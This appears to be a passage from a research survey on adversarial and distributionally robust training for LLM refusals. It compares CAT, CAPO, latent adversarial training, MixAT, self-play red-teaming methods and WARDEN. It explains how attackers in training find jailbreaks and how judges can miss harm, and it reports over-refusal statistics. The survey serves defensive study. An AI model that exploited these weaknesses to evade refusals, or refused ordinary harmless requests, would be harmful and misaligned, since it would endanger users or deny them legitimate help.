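A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. A continuous attack changes those numbers slightly instead of the words. The gradient shows how to adjust each number to make the harmful answer more probable, so the search needs only a few steps.

Xhonneux and colleagues use this attack in their method CAT. For each request, CAT makes ten small adjustments to the embeddings and then trains on the toward, away and utility losses. The total change to each token's embedding is limited to ε, which they set at 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding, depending on the model. The altered embeddings usually match no real words, so nobody could type the attack. The hope is that a model that resists these changes will also resist changes of wording.

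Continuous attacks are appealing because they need less computation. Each attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, and Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that a whole training run takes 299 times fewer passes. These counts overstate the advantage, because a GPU can run many passes at once. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, report that their method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. *MixAT* (2025) estimates that training a 7-billion-parameter model costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT.

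CAPO, the preference version of CAT, drops the utility data. It compares the model in training, which sees the altered request, with a frozen copy of the original model, which sees the plain one. Let *r* be the probability of the refusal divided by the probability of the harmful answer, and let *r*₀ be the same ratio for the frozen copy. CAPO minimizes

(log *r* − log *r*₀ − 1/(2β))²,

where β is a setting. Suppose the original model favours the refusal by 95 to 1 on the plain request, and the attack has brought the ratio down to 1 to 2. With β at 0.25, the loss is about 52. It reaches zero when the model favours the refusal by about 700 to 1 under attack, which is a stronger preference than the original model had without one. Going beyond that raises the loss again, so the model has no reason to drift ever further from the original. That is why CAPO can do without the utility data. Giving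 the frozen copy the altered request as well made training unstable.

### Perturbing the model's internal activations

Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper into the model, to the activations, which are the numbers the model computes in its middle layers as it processes a prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that these layers represent more abstract features than the embeddings do, so an attack there may reach the harmful behaviour more directly. They perturb four layers spread through the network and limit the size of the perturbation separately in each. The attacker can change activations only at the prompt's tokens, not at the answer's.

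Their attacker is targeted, meaning it steers the model toward a specific harmful answer. Earlier versions were untargeted and only pushed the model away from the desired answer. In their comparison, training with the untargeted version protected the model about as well against some jailbreaks and much worse against others. For their main jailbreak experiments, they combined the targeted attack with a continuous attack on the embeddings.

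An activation attack can put the model into internal states that no prompt would produce. Training against those states may be wasted effort, or it may teach the model to refuse too readily. The evidence on over-refusal is mixed. Sheshadri and colleagues report that a Llama 3 model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied latent adversarial training to a Llama 3.1 model, and its compliance on a test of alarming but harmless requests fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. The two tests use different requests, which may explain part of the gap. *MixAT* also reports that when its team trained such models with the official code, the models lost a lot of usefulness for small gains in robustness, so the method is probably sensitive to its settings.

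### Combining paraphrases with continuous attacks

A continuous attack adjusts the embeddings of the tokens already in a prompt, so it cannot lengthen a ten-word request into a two-page role-play. Training against the attack can protect a model from such role-plays only if the resulting robustness generalizes to them.

MixAT deals with this by paraphrasing the request before running the continuous attack on it. A language model writes the paraphrase, following a persuasion strategy drawn at random from a set of 40. Half the training batches use paraphrases and half use plain requests. When the share of paraphrases was high, models could become less robust to plain harmful requests because they saw too few of them.

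A simpler alternative to MixAT is to train on paraphrases in some batches and continuous attacks in others. This covers the paraphrases and inputs close to each plain request. MixAT also covers inputs close to each paraphrase, and it generally gave lower attack success rates.

Only the continuous part of MixAT searches for the model's current weaknesses, since MixAT picks its strategies at random. This keeps training cheap, at about $11 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Adding GCG strings to a tenth of the training examples improved resistance to GCG but raised the training time from about two hours to 16 on the same hardware.

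### One model in both roles

The attacker can also be a language model, which can rewrite a request in any way. A choice of words has no smooth gradient to follow, so these designs use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an output, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat outputs that scored well.

In Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu and colleagues, a single model plays both attacker and defender. Each round of the game runs as follows:

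1. The attacker receives a seed, which is a plainly worded request from a fixed data set.
2. It reasons privately and rewrites the seed to mislead the defender.
3. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt, reasons privately and answers.
4. A separate judge model labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.
5. Both roles receive their rewards, and training updates the shared parameters.

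Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The attacker tries to make these requests look dangerous while keeping them harmless, and it wins if the model refuses.

The defender's reward has two parts, one that scores harm and one that scores correct refusal, and the attacker receives the opposite of each. In the next table, each part counts for one point for illustration.

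| Prompt | Defender's answer | Harm | Refusal | Defender's total | Attacker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer, no refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

These points penalize the defender half as much for over-refusal as for a harmful answer. A safe, partly helpful answer to a harmful request also earns no more points than an unnecessary refusal, so the scoring is better suited to developers who want refusals than to those who follow OpenAI's safe-completion approach.

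The attacker could cheat by turning a harmless seed into a harmful request. A faithfulness term discourages this by giving the attacker a point when the judge puts the rewritten prompt in the same class as the seed and taking one away otherwise. The size of this term matters, because under the illustrative points an attacker that cheats and gets a harmful answer still scores 2 − 1 = 1, the same as one that keeps the seed harmless and provokes an unnecessary refusal. When Liu and colleagues trained only the attacker against a fixed defender, faithfulness dropped markedly.

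The two roles pull the same parameters in opposite directions, so the method rescales each role's rewards separately before updating the model. Training takes 44% to 48% longer than the same reinforcement learning on static attack data. Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at the game's equilibrium would be safe by the judge's standard, but real training may never reach that equilibrium.

### Separate attackers and cooperative partners

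In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) object to using one model as both attacker and defender. They argue that a model that writes harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe as a defender. Sharing one model may also teach the attacker to refuse to write attacks. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker and the defender are separate models that train at the same time. For the Llama experiments, they had to use an attacker that had already been modified not to refuse, because the ordinary model declined to write attacks.

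AdvGame also drops the rule that one side's gain must equal the other's loss. Under that rule, an attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for fuller compliance on harmful seeds and more evasive answers on harmless ones, so gibberish helps neither side.

The scoring also differs. The attacker writes two versions of each seed, the defender answers them, and a judge picks the better of the two results instead of scoring each one. A version that changes the seed's meaning always loses to one that keeps it. AdvGame produced lower attack success rates than Self-RedTeam on most of the tests that Paulus and colleagues ran, but it changes the rewards, the judge and the training algorithm as well as separating the models, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the separation contributes.

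*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes WaltzRL, in which the second model is a helper. It reads the first model's answer, decides whether the answer is unsafe or needlessly evasive, and suggests a revision. An answer scores 1 if it is neither and 0 otherwise. The helper's main reward is the score after the revision minus the score before it, so the reward is 1 if the advice fixes a bad answer and −1 if it makes a good answer bad. The helper receives this reward only if it judged the original answer correctly. Without this condition, its judgments got worse during training.

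WaltzRL takes its prompts from a fixed data set and doesn't search for new jailbreaks, so it counts as training on static attack data under the definitions used here. It still cut the rate of unsafe answers on WildJailbreak from 39.0% to 4.6%, which shows that a low rate is possible without an attacker in training. But that figure is for the main model and its helper working together, so a developer would have to run both for every user.

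Other recent designs change the self-play game. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also uses one model as both attacker and defender, and it stores the rounds in which either role did badly so that the model can train on them again. This is something like upweighting hard examples inside the attacker's loop. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the judge along with the attacker and the defender, on the grounds that a fixed judge cannot keep up with them. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains one attacker against a collection of different defenders.

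### What each attacker cannot reach

All these attackers search a limited space, and the limits differ by design.

| Design | What the attacker changes | Main limits on the search |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | A string added to the request | A pool of 180 prompts, five search steps per visit |
| CAT and CAPO | The embeddings of the request | A size limit, ten search steps |
| Latent adversarial training | Activations in four layers | A size limit for each layer |
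| MixAT | The wording, then the embeddings | 40 paraphrase strategies, a size limit |
| Self-RedTeam | The whole wording | Faithfulness to the seed, the judge, one rewrite per round |
| AdvGame | The whole wording | Faithfulness, the judge, a penalty for straying from ordinary text |

Every design in the table starts from seed requests and tries to keep their meaning. The attacker can therefore find new ways to disguise the harmful requests in the data, but it won't add a kind of harm that the seeds leave out. If a developer forgot to collect requests about stalking, either kind of training would leave that gap. Reweighting could help with harms that have few seeds, while an attacker that works through the seeds in their original proportions would not correct that imbalance.

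Even the grammar of the seeds can matter. Harmful requests in common training sets tend to be commands. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a model trained with R2D2 refused both "Tell me a story" and a request for bomb-making instructions when they were phrased as commands, but answered both when they began with "Could you please". The model had apparently learned to refuse commands, because adding strings to the end of a command never turns it into a polite question.

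For continuous attacks, the size limit, ε, sets the balance between safety and usefulness. In experiments on a Gemma model, larger values of ε made CAPO-trained models more robust but less capable. No value of ε corresponds to "any paraphrase a person might write", so developers have to choose it by trial and error.

Search budgets are harder to compare. Paulus and colleagues allowed each AdvGame run up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours, while MixAT used about two GPU-hours on the same type of GPU for a model of similar size. AdvGame uses the extra computing to train an attacker that can invent its own wording. But that attacker gets only two tries each time training reaches a seed, and each attack is a single prompt. A real attacker could try hundreds of times or build up to a request over a long conversation. AdvGame also deliberately leaves out unreadable strings, partly because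 other defences can filter them.

Attackers that write whole prompts are limited by the judge that scores the answers. If the judge misses a certain kind of harmful answer, the defender gets full reward for giving it, and training may make such answers more common. When Paulus and colleagues replaced their pairwise judge with one that scored each answer separately, the attack success rate rose from 4.7% to 14.1% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 30.8% on WildJailbreak. Validation scores during training had looked better with this weaker judge, because it also produced those scores. R2D2 and the continuous methods need no judge during training, but their attackers aim for particular harmful answers written in advance, so an alteration that leads to a different harmful answer doesn't count as a success.

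Finally, an attacker tends to repeat what works. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, a single tactic eventually made up 86.3% of its attacks, regardless of how varied the seeds were. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%, presumably because each one worked less well once the defender learned to resist it. *GPT-Red* also reports that training against several defenders made the attacks more diverse.

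Training the defender alongside the attacker may not be enough to keep attacks varied, however. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker and a separate defender together for 12 rounds and rewarded the attacker only for success. In three runs, the variety of its attacks on a given request fell to between 61% and 63% of its level before training. This doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, who compared self-play with an attacker facing a fixed defender, while Tava compared the same attacker before and after training. Self-play could slow the loss of variety without stopping it. In Tava's runs, the attacks became more successful as they became less varied, so a developer who tracked only the attacker's success rate would have missed the loss.

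## What theory says each method can guarantee

A guarantee for a robust training method is an upper limit on the loss that holds for every distribution in the method's uncertainty set. The sets used by reweighting and by training with an attacker differ mainly in whether they contain inputs that are missing from the training data.

### Unseen inputs have zero weight

Most reweighting methods limit how far the weights may move with an f-divergence, a family of measures that includes the KL divergence. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, give the general form. For a training distribution *p* and another distribution *q*,

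divergence = mean under *p* of f(*q*/*p*),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The ratio *q*/*p* is the weight on each example. The worst case is the largest weighted loss for which the divergence stays within a limit δ.

Under this definition, *q* can give an input positive probability only if *p* does. If *p* is a training set of *n* examples, each example has probability 1/*n* and everything else has probability zero. The worst case is therefore always another distribution over the same examples, as Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. This holds for any δ. It also holds for group DRO, because a mixture of existing groups contains only existing examples.

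Suppose reweighting has reduced the failure rate to 5% in every group, but a share *s* of later requests are of kinds missing from the data. The guarantee then limits the overall failure rate only to 5% × (1 − *s*) + 100% × *s*. If *s* is 10%, the limit is 14.5%. If the data contain no requests in cipher and an attacker sends only those, *s* is 1 and the limit is 100%. The true rate may be much lower because models generalize, but the guarantee doesn't cover that.

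Even if *p* is the distribution of all real requests, which includes ciphers, training uses only a sample from it. If one request in a million is in cipher, a sample of 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of containing none.

### Uncertainty sets that reach new inputs

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) measures the difference between distributions by the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average change to examples that turns one distribution into the other, where c(*z*, *z*₀) is the size of the change from example *z*₀ to *z*. If changing one word counts as 1 and the limit ρ is an average of 0.5 per prompt, the worst case can change one word in half of the prompts, or five words in a tenth of them. The changed prompts can all be new, whereas the KL divergence from the training set to such a distribution would be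 infinite.

Sinha and colleagues put an infinite penalty on changing the correct label, so an attack can alter only the input. The corresponding rule in refusal training is that a rewritten harmful request must stay harmful.

Searching over all distributions within the budget sounds hopeless, but a duality result reduces it to a separate search for each example. For a charge γ per unit of cost, define

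φ(*z*₀) = max over *z* of [ ℓ(*z*) − γ × c(*z*, *z*₀) ].

This is the highest loss an attacker can reach from *z*₀, minus the charge for getting there. The worst expected loss within the budget equals

min over γ ≥ 0 of [ γρ + mean of φ over the training examples ].

Training with an attacker is therefore also a kind of distributionally robust optimization, but its uncertainty set differs from group DRO's. The usual version sets the same maximum change for every example. This makes the attack slightly weaker than one that limits only the average change, which can leave some examples alone and change others more.

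The same expression gives a certificate. With high probability, the worst expected loss on new data within budget ρ is at most the sum of γρ, the mean of φ, and an error term that shrinks as the training set grows. Reweighting has no comparable guarantee for altered inputs.

But computing the certificate requires finding the true maximum in φ. Sinha and colleagues can do this when the loss is smooth and γ is large, because the charge then curves more sharply than the loss, and the difference between them has a single peak that following the gradient will reach. In networks built from ReLUs, a common component that isn't smooth, finding the worst alteration is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently in every case. A large γ also corresponds to a small budget, so the certificate is useful mainly for small changes, such as imperceptible changes to an image. For large changes, Sinha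 and colleagues describe their method as a heuristic like any other, and it did worse than rival heuristics against large attacks. They also warn that the bounds may be too loose for security-critical uses.

Few jailbreaks are small changes in this sense, because a long role-play is far from a short request under any distance measure that counts words. A developer could choose a measure that places role-plays close to short requests, but so many prompts would then fall within the allowed distance that nobody could find the worst one. Attackers that rewrite whole prompts can reach new inputs, as a Wasserstein set does, but they don't provide its certificate.

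WARDEN, by Zhang and colleagues, combines the two kinds of set. A continuous attack generates the new inputs, and an f-divergence limits how far the weights may shift among them.

### Why the worst tail ranks models like the average

Reweighting individual examples can also fail to change how models rank by attack success rate, even for inputs that are in the data. This rate is the mean of a zero-one loss, which is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Hu and colleagues prove that under a zero-one loss, the f-divergence worst case ranks models in the same order as their average failure rate, provided that the worst case is below 100%.

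Reweighting can increase the average loss only by moving weight from successes to failures. All failures have the same loss, so only their number matters, not which of them gain weight.

CVaR, the mean loss over the worst fraction α of the examples, shows this most simply. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, derive the formula

CVaR = min(1, failure rate / α).

With 1,000 requests and α at 10%, the worst tail holds 100 requests. If a model fails on 20 requests, all 20 fall in that tail, so its CVaR is 20%. A model that fails on 40 has a CVaR of 40%. Every model that fails on 100 or more has a CVaR of 100%, so CVaR can't be used to compare those models.

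*Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) extends the result to many other measures, including the log-sum-exp form. The next table applies four measures to the same two models. Its KL limit comes from Hu and colleagues' experiments.

| Measure | 2% of requests fail | 4% of requests fail |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2% | 4% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Worst case within a KL divergence of 0.5 | 27% | 35% |
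| Log-sum-exp, temperature 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

A developer who compared models by the attack success rate on each model's own worst 10% of requests would therefore pick the same model as one who used the overall rate, unless the worst-10% rate reached 100%.

Training uses a smooth loss instead of counting failures, so the theorem doesn't show what reweighting does during training. Hu and colleagues have two further results for smooth losses. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, reweighted training leads to the best classifier for the original training distribution, as average-loss training does. With limited data, any solution that reweighted training converges to is also a solution of average-loss training with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily, so reweighting mainly makes the model more sensitive to outliers. But the steeper-loss result covers only models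 that output a single number, and Holland's results for smooth losses cover only two-way classification. A refusal is a sequence of tokens, so these results are only suggestive for refusal training.

The zero-one result also assumes that a model always answers a given request in the same way. Chat models usually sample their answers, so each request has its own chance of failure. A model that always fails on the same 2% of requests has the same average failure rate as one that fails on each request with probability 2%, but the first has a CVaR at 10% of 20% and the second has 2%. Zhai and colleagues use randomness to lower CVaR by training several classifiers and choosing one at random for each input.

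Randomness helps less against an attacker who can retry. Over 90 independent tries, the second model would give at least one harmful answer on 84% of requests, while the first would still fail on only 2%. Spreading failures thinly across requests improves the worst-tail score but can make the model easier to exploit.

### Why groups make a difference

Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to weighting each example separately, which allows individual failures to gain weight on their own. They propose giving all examples in a group the same weight, so that a failure can gain weight only if the successes in its group do too. The weighting then depends on how the failures are distributed across groups.

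Take two models and the earlier data set of 900 direct requests, 90 role-plays and ten translations.

| | Direct | Role-play | Translated | Average | Worst 10% | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 1% | 30% | 1.3% | 12.9% | 30% |
| Model B | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5.0% | 50.0% | 5% |

Model A is better on average and on the worst 10% of examples, but Model B is better on the worst group. Which one is safer in use depends on *t*, the share of requests that are translated. Model A fails on 1% + 29% × *t* of requests, so Model B is safer when *t* is above about 14%.

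A limit on how far the group weights may move can therefore change which model is chosen. In one version of the method, Hu and colleagues set the limit at a Pearson divergence of 0.5. In this example, that would let the share of translated requests rise from 1% to about 8%. Model A would then fail on 3.3% of requests and still be ahead. Group DRO sets no such limit, which makes sense if an attacker can choose the language.

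Hu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on eight small data sets, grouping the examples by their correct labels. On all eight, reweighting individual examples gave a higher average error than training on the average loss. On seven of them, reweighting whole groups lowered the error under the worst shift between groups. On a letter-recognition task, that error fell from 36.6% to 22.5%, while the average error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%.

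Group distributionally robust training avoids the theorem because it assumes that only the proportions of the groups change, while the examples within each group stay much the same. Future role-plays, for example, have to resemble those in training. If an attacker invents a new kind of role-play, the guarantee no longer applies, even though the prompt can still be labeled a role-play.

### When the weights stop mattering

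Even well-chosen groups may make no difference to the final model. Zhai and colleagues (2022) study group DRO and all other methods that assign weights to the training examples at each step and train on the weighted loss. They prove that, under certain conditions, these methods all produce nearly the same model as average-loss training.

A toy model shows why. It scores each request by adding one parameter for each of the request's features, and a score of 1 means refusal while 0 means compliance. The parameter for a harmful subject starts at 0, and those for translation and cipher start at −1, so the model initially tends to comply with disguised requests. The two training examples are a direct harmful request and a translated one, both with a target of 1. The next table uses a squared loss and a step size of 0.5.

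| Harmful request | 10 steps, weights 99% and 1% | 10 steps, equal weights | Either weighting, trained to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1 |
| Translated | 0.07 | 0.96 | 1 |
| In cipher | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0 |

Each update adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters, and the weights affect only the size of those multiples. Only one set of parameters reachable this way fits both examples, so both weightings eventually reach it, though equal weights do so much sooner. Neither example has the cipher feature, so no update changes the cipher parameter. The model therefore never learns to refuse ciphers under any weighting, but adding a single cipher example to the data would fix this.

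The general theorem for linear models assumes more parameters than examples, a squared loss and linearly independent training inputs, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Under these conditions, any reweighting that brings the training loss to zero produces the same model, which depends only on the data and the starting point. Zhai and colleagues extend this result to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. The extension assumes a fully connected network, small training steps, training that continues indefinitely and example weights that settle at fixed values above zero. CVaR may not meet the last condition because it gives many examples a weight of zero.

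A penalty that keeps the parameters near their starting values changes the outcome only if it is strong enough to stop the model from fitting the data. If the training loss still falls below some small ε, the outputs differ from those of average-loss training by at most order √ε. Consistent with this, Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO needed a strong penalty or early stopping.

Brief fine-tuning meets only some of these conditions. A model with 7 billion parameters fine-tuned on 5,000 safety examples has more parameters than examples. But language models aren't wide fully connected networks, and their training loss is closer to the logistic loss used in classification than to a squared loss. For the logistic loss, the theorem covers linear models, but it covers wide networks only with a penalty, because without one the parameters grow without limit and the comparison with a linear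 model no longer holds.

The length of training probably matters most. A few passes over the data are more like the table's ten-step columns, where the weights make a large difference. Zhai and colleagues accept that reweighting can beat average-loss training on some easy tasks when training stops early, though they cite benchmarks of real applications where it brought no significant gain. Refusals often open with stock phrases, which are easy to fit, so the weights may lose their effect even in a short run.

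A developer can check this by looking at each group's training loss after average-loss training. If the loss on translated requests is already close to zero, reweighting the groups will probably achieve little. If it is still high, the theorem gives no reason to expect reweighting to fail.

Zhai and colleagues suggest collecting more data or starting from a better pretrained model, since these determine the final model. They also suggest loss functions that give small groups a wider margin for error. Training with an attacker is one way to get more data, because every new attack prompt becomes a training example.

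### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove the strongest guarantee for attackers that write whole prompts. It applies to Self-RedTeam, a game in which one model plays both attacker and defender. In a simplified version of the game, the defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer and between 0 and 1 for a safe one, and the attacker tries to minimize that score. The theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy, the defender answers every possible prompt safely.

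The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the defender answers some prompt unsafely.
2. An attacker that always sends this prompt holds the defender to −1, the lowest possible score.
3. At equilibrium the attacker cannot do better by switching, so the equilibrium score must also be −1.
4. The defender could then refuse everything and score at least 0, so it was not at equilibrium after all.

Unlike any reweighting guarantee, the theorem covers prompts that nobody has written yet. But it describes an equilibrium and doesn't show that training will reach one, as Liu and colleagues say. They stopped training after 200 steps, when the defender answered nearly all of its own attacker's prompts safely. At an equilibrium, it would have to answer every other attacker's prompts safely too.

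"Safe" also means safe according to the reward model that acts as judge, so a defender at equilibrium may still give harmful answers that the judge fails to flag. The judge may also label a well-disguised jailbreak prompt harmless but correctly label the answer harmful. In the scoring used for training, the harmful answer then loses points for harm but gains points for not refusing, while a refusal gains points for being harmless but loses points for refusing. If the two parts count equally, both responses score zero and training doesn't favor the refusal. This breaks the theorem's assumption that a harmful answer always gets the lowest score.

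The result is weaker still for a defender that samples its answers, because the proof treats the answer to each prompt as fixed. The same argument then shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least zero. If safe answers score 1, up to half of the answers to a prompt could be harmful without violating this bound.

The real game also has rules on faithfulness to the seed and on over-refusal, which the simplified game lacks. Liu and colleagues treat these rules as limits on the allowed strategies and argue that the theorem still applies, with safety guaranteed against any attacker that obeys them. But one rule is that the defender must not refuse harmless requests, which excludes the strategy of refusing everything used in step 4. Assuming that some permitted defender answers every prompt safely would repair the argument, but whether training can produce such a defender remains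 the practical problem.

### Incomplete data and weak attacks

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, ask what goes wrong before any ideal endpoint. Their target is the population robust risk, which is the average, over real pairs of prompts and harmful answers, of the highest loss an attack can cause near each prompt. They argue that training falls short of it through two kinds of error:

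- Data error arises because the training prompts don't represent the prompts people write.
- Attack error arises because the search around each prompt misses the worst alteration.

Most work on training with an attacker has focused on reducing the attack error. A continuous attack may search thoroughly around each of 1,000 prompts without ever coming near a request in the past tense or in another language. Hu and colleagues attribute the success of such simple rewordings to data error.

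The paper's method, Distributional Adversarial Training, addresses both errors. A diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, receives a harmful answer and writes prompts that could have led to it. A continuous attack then alters the embeddings of those prompts, and the model being defended trains on the result.

The theorem behind the method limits the data error. Let *M* be the largest size of the loss, positive or negative. Let ε be the total variation distance between real and generated prompts for the same harmful answer, averaged over answers. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of prompts. Then

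|risk on real prompts − risk on generated prompts| ≤ 2*M*ε.

If the two distributions differ by 5% (ε = 0.05), turning one into the other means moving 5% of the probability from some prompts to others. Each move can change the loss by at most 2*M*, from −*M* to *M*, so the average changes by at most 2*M* × 0.05. When *M* is 1, the two risks differ by at most 0.1. When ε is 1, the bound equals the whole range of the loss, so it gives the developer no information.

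Nobody can measure ε directly, because the true distribution of prompts is unknown. Hu and colleagues show that the generated prompts are varied and often work on other models, which is encouraging but doesn't give a value for ε. Their experiments also depart from the theorem's assumptions. They generated 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour and kept the 16 that worked best against the model, so the training prompts no longer followed the distribution that ε describes. The theorem also requires a bounded loss, but they removed the cut-offs that earlier continuous training used to keep the loss from falling too far, because the models became more robust without them.

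The bound leaves out the attack error because both risks are defined as if the search finds the exact worst alteration. In the experiments, the search stopped after 20 or 40 steps, with practically no limit on how far it could move the embeddings. With no limit, the exact worst case would hardly depend on the starting prompt, because an attack could turn any prompt into any other of the same length. Better prompts can help in practice by giving a short search a better place to start, but the theorem doesn't model this.

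It also assumes that the harmful answers follow their true distribution, whereas training takes them from a fixed data set. A kind of harm missing from that data set stays uncovered, as does one missing from a set of seed requests. Because the risk is an average over likely prompts, a rare jailbreak barely affects it, even one that works every time. The risk also counts only harmful answers, so it doesn't measure over-refusal.

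Total variation is also useful for comparing reweighting with an attacker. If a share *s* of real prompts are of kinds missing from the data, every reweighting of the data gives those kinds zero probability. Its total variation distance from the real prompts is then at least *s*, so a bound of this type cannot fall below 2*Ms*. Lowering the bound further requires adding prompts of the missing kinds in roughly realistic proportions. A generator or an attacker may supply them, but one that produces only unreadable strings would add new inputs without bringing the data much closer to what most people write.

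## Experiments that change the weights

To measure what reweighting adds to refusal training, an experiment has to keep the training prompts the same and change only their weights. Few experiments do this. The most direct one, WARDEN, reweights prompts that an attacker has already altered, so it tests reweighting alongside an attacker. The other experiments either use methods other than group DRO or don't test jailbreaks.

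### WARDEN's weights on attacked prompts

WARDEN builds on three continuous methods, CAT, CAPO and MixAT. Zhang and colleagues kept each method's attacks, data and training budget, and replaced only the average loss on attacked prompts with the KL-weighted version, computed within each batch. They still used the ordinary average for the losses on any harmless requests in the training data.

The two main versions of WARDEN set the temperature differently. The learned version starts the temperature at 5 and adjusts it gradually during training. The computed version solves for the temperature at every step, given a limit on how far the weights may move.

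Zhang and colleagues tested four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench. They sent the requests plainly, inside human-written jailbreaks, with GCG strings, and through AutoDAN, an automated search for readable jailbreaks. They also asked 40 simple harmless questions to check for over-refusal. On most of these tests, one request changes the score by 2.5 percentage points.

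The next table shows the attack success rate averaged over the four attacks. It uses the computed version for CAPO and CAT, and the learned version, the only version published, for MixAT.

| Method and model | ASR, unweighted | ASR, weighted | Harmless questions answered, unweighted | Harmless questions answered, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPO, Mistral | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| CAPO, Zephyr | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
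| CAPO, Llama 2 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| CAT, Mistral | 10.0% | 5.8% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
| CAT, Zephyr | 7.5% | 6.3% | 90.0% | 97.5% |
| CAT, Llama 2 | 10.6% | 6.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| CAT, Llama 3 | 6.3% | 4.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| MixAT, Zephyr | 1.3% | 0.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| MixAT, Llama 3 | 3.1% | 1.3% | 90.0% | 100.0% |

Reweighting helped most with CAPO on Mistral. It cut the plain harmful requests that the model answered from 27 to 13 out of 40, and successful GCG attacks from 22 to 11. Sampling error in a set of 40 requests is unlikely to explain changes this large. But CAPO without reweighting had worked badly on this model, which still answered two thirds of plain harmful requests after training. CAT without reweighting reduced the average attack success rate on Mistral to 10.0%, about half the rate of reweighted CAPO, so the choice of training method mattered more than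 reweighting.

On Zephyr, CAPO cut the attack success rate by almost half, but the number of harmless questions that the model answered also fell, from 39 to 19. This makes the result much less impressive, because a model that answers half as many simple questions will also give fewer harmful answers. The learned version had the same problem, and its attack success rate on human-written jailbreaks rose from 13% to 24%. On Llama 2, reweighting CAPO reduced over-refusal and left the attack success rate near zero.

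With CAT, the gains were one to four points, and most remaining failures came from GCG. Reweighting cut successful GCG attacks from 13 to 7 on Mistral and from 9 to 7 on Llama 3.

Differences this small can arise without any reweighting. Zhang and colleagues tested both CAT models that others had released and ones they retrained from the public code. On Llama 3, the released model had an average attack success rate of 1.3% and the retrained one 6.3%, a bigger gap than the computed weights produced. The retrained model did slightly worse than Llama 3 with no extra training, which had a rate of 5.0%. The learned version of WARDEN reached 0% on Llama 3, but it answered only 26 of the 40 harmless questions. For MixAT, the unweighted results come only from released models, so retraining may explain some of the improvement.

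Zhang and colleagues also tuned WARDEN more than the unweighted methods, choosing its settings separately for each model and method but leaving the others at their existing settings.

### How strong the weights should be

On Mistral with CAPO, the average attack success rate was lowest when the limit on the KL divergence was about 0.1. This limit allows only fairly mild reweighting, in which the hardest tenth of a batch can rise from 10% of the weight to about 26% at most. In the earlier example with three groups, it would let the translated prompts rise from 1% to about 8%, whereas a single group DRO update gave them 73%. Larger limits made the model less robust, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to training on too few examples. The best limit probably depends on the model and method, because they chose 0.5 to 0.8 for CAT on the two Llama models.

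With the temperature fixed at 5, the attack success rate was 53.6%, worse than the 44.1% without reweighting. In the same comparison, the rate was 36.9% for the learned version and 20.6% for the computed version.

Oddly, the fixed temperature did worse than both no reweighting and the computed temperature. If sharper weights simply worked better, its result should have fallen between those two, because no reweighting is equivalent to an infinitely high temperature and the computed temperature drops quickly during training. The learned version also starts at 5 and changes only gradually, yet its attack success rate was 17 points lower than with the fixed temperature. Adapting the temperature during training may matter a great deal, or separate runs of the same method may vary widely. Repeated runs would help tell these explanations apart.

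Zhang and colleagues trained every model, weighted or not, against an attacker, so their results show that weights can improve some kinds of training with an attacker, but not that they can replace the attacker. Testing that would require setting the size of the attack to zero and applying the same KL weights to the plain requests. The original chat models in the comparison can't stand in for this test because they had none of the extra refusal training. Zhang and colleagues also warn that reweighting hard examples "does not guarantee robustness to substantially different unseen attacks".

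### Group DRO against harmful fine-tuning

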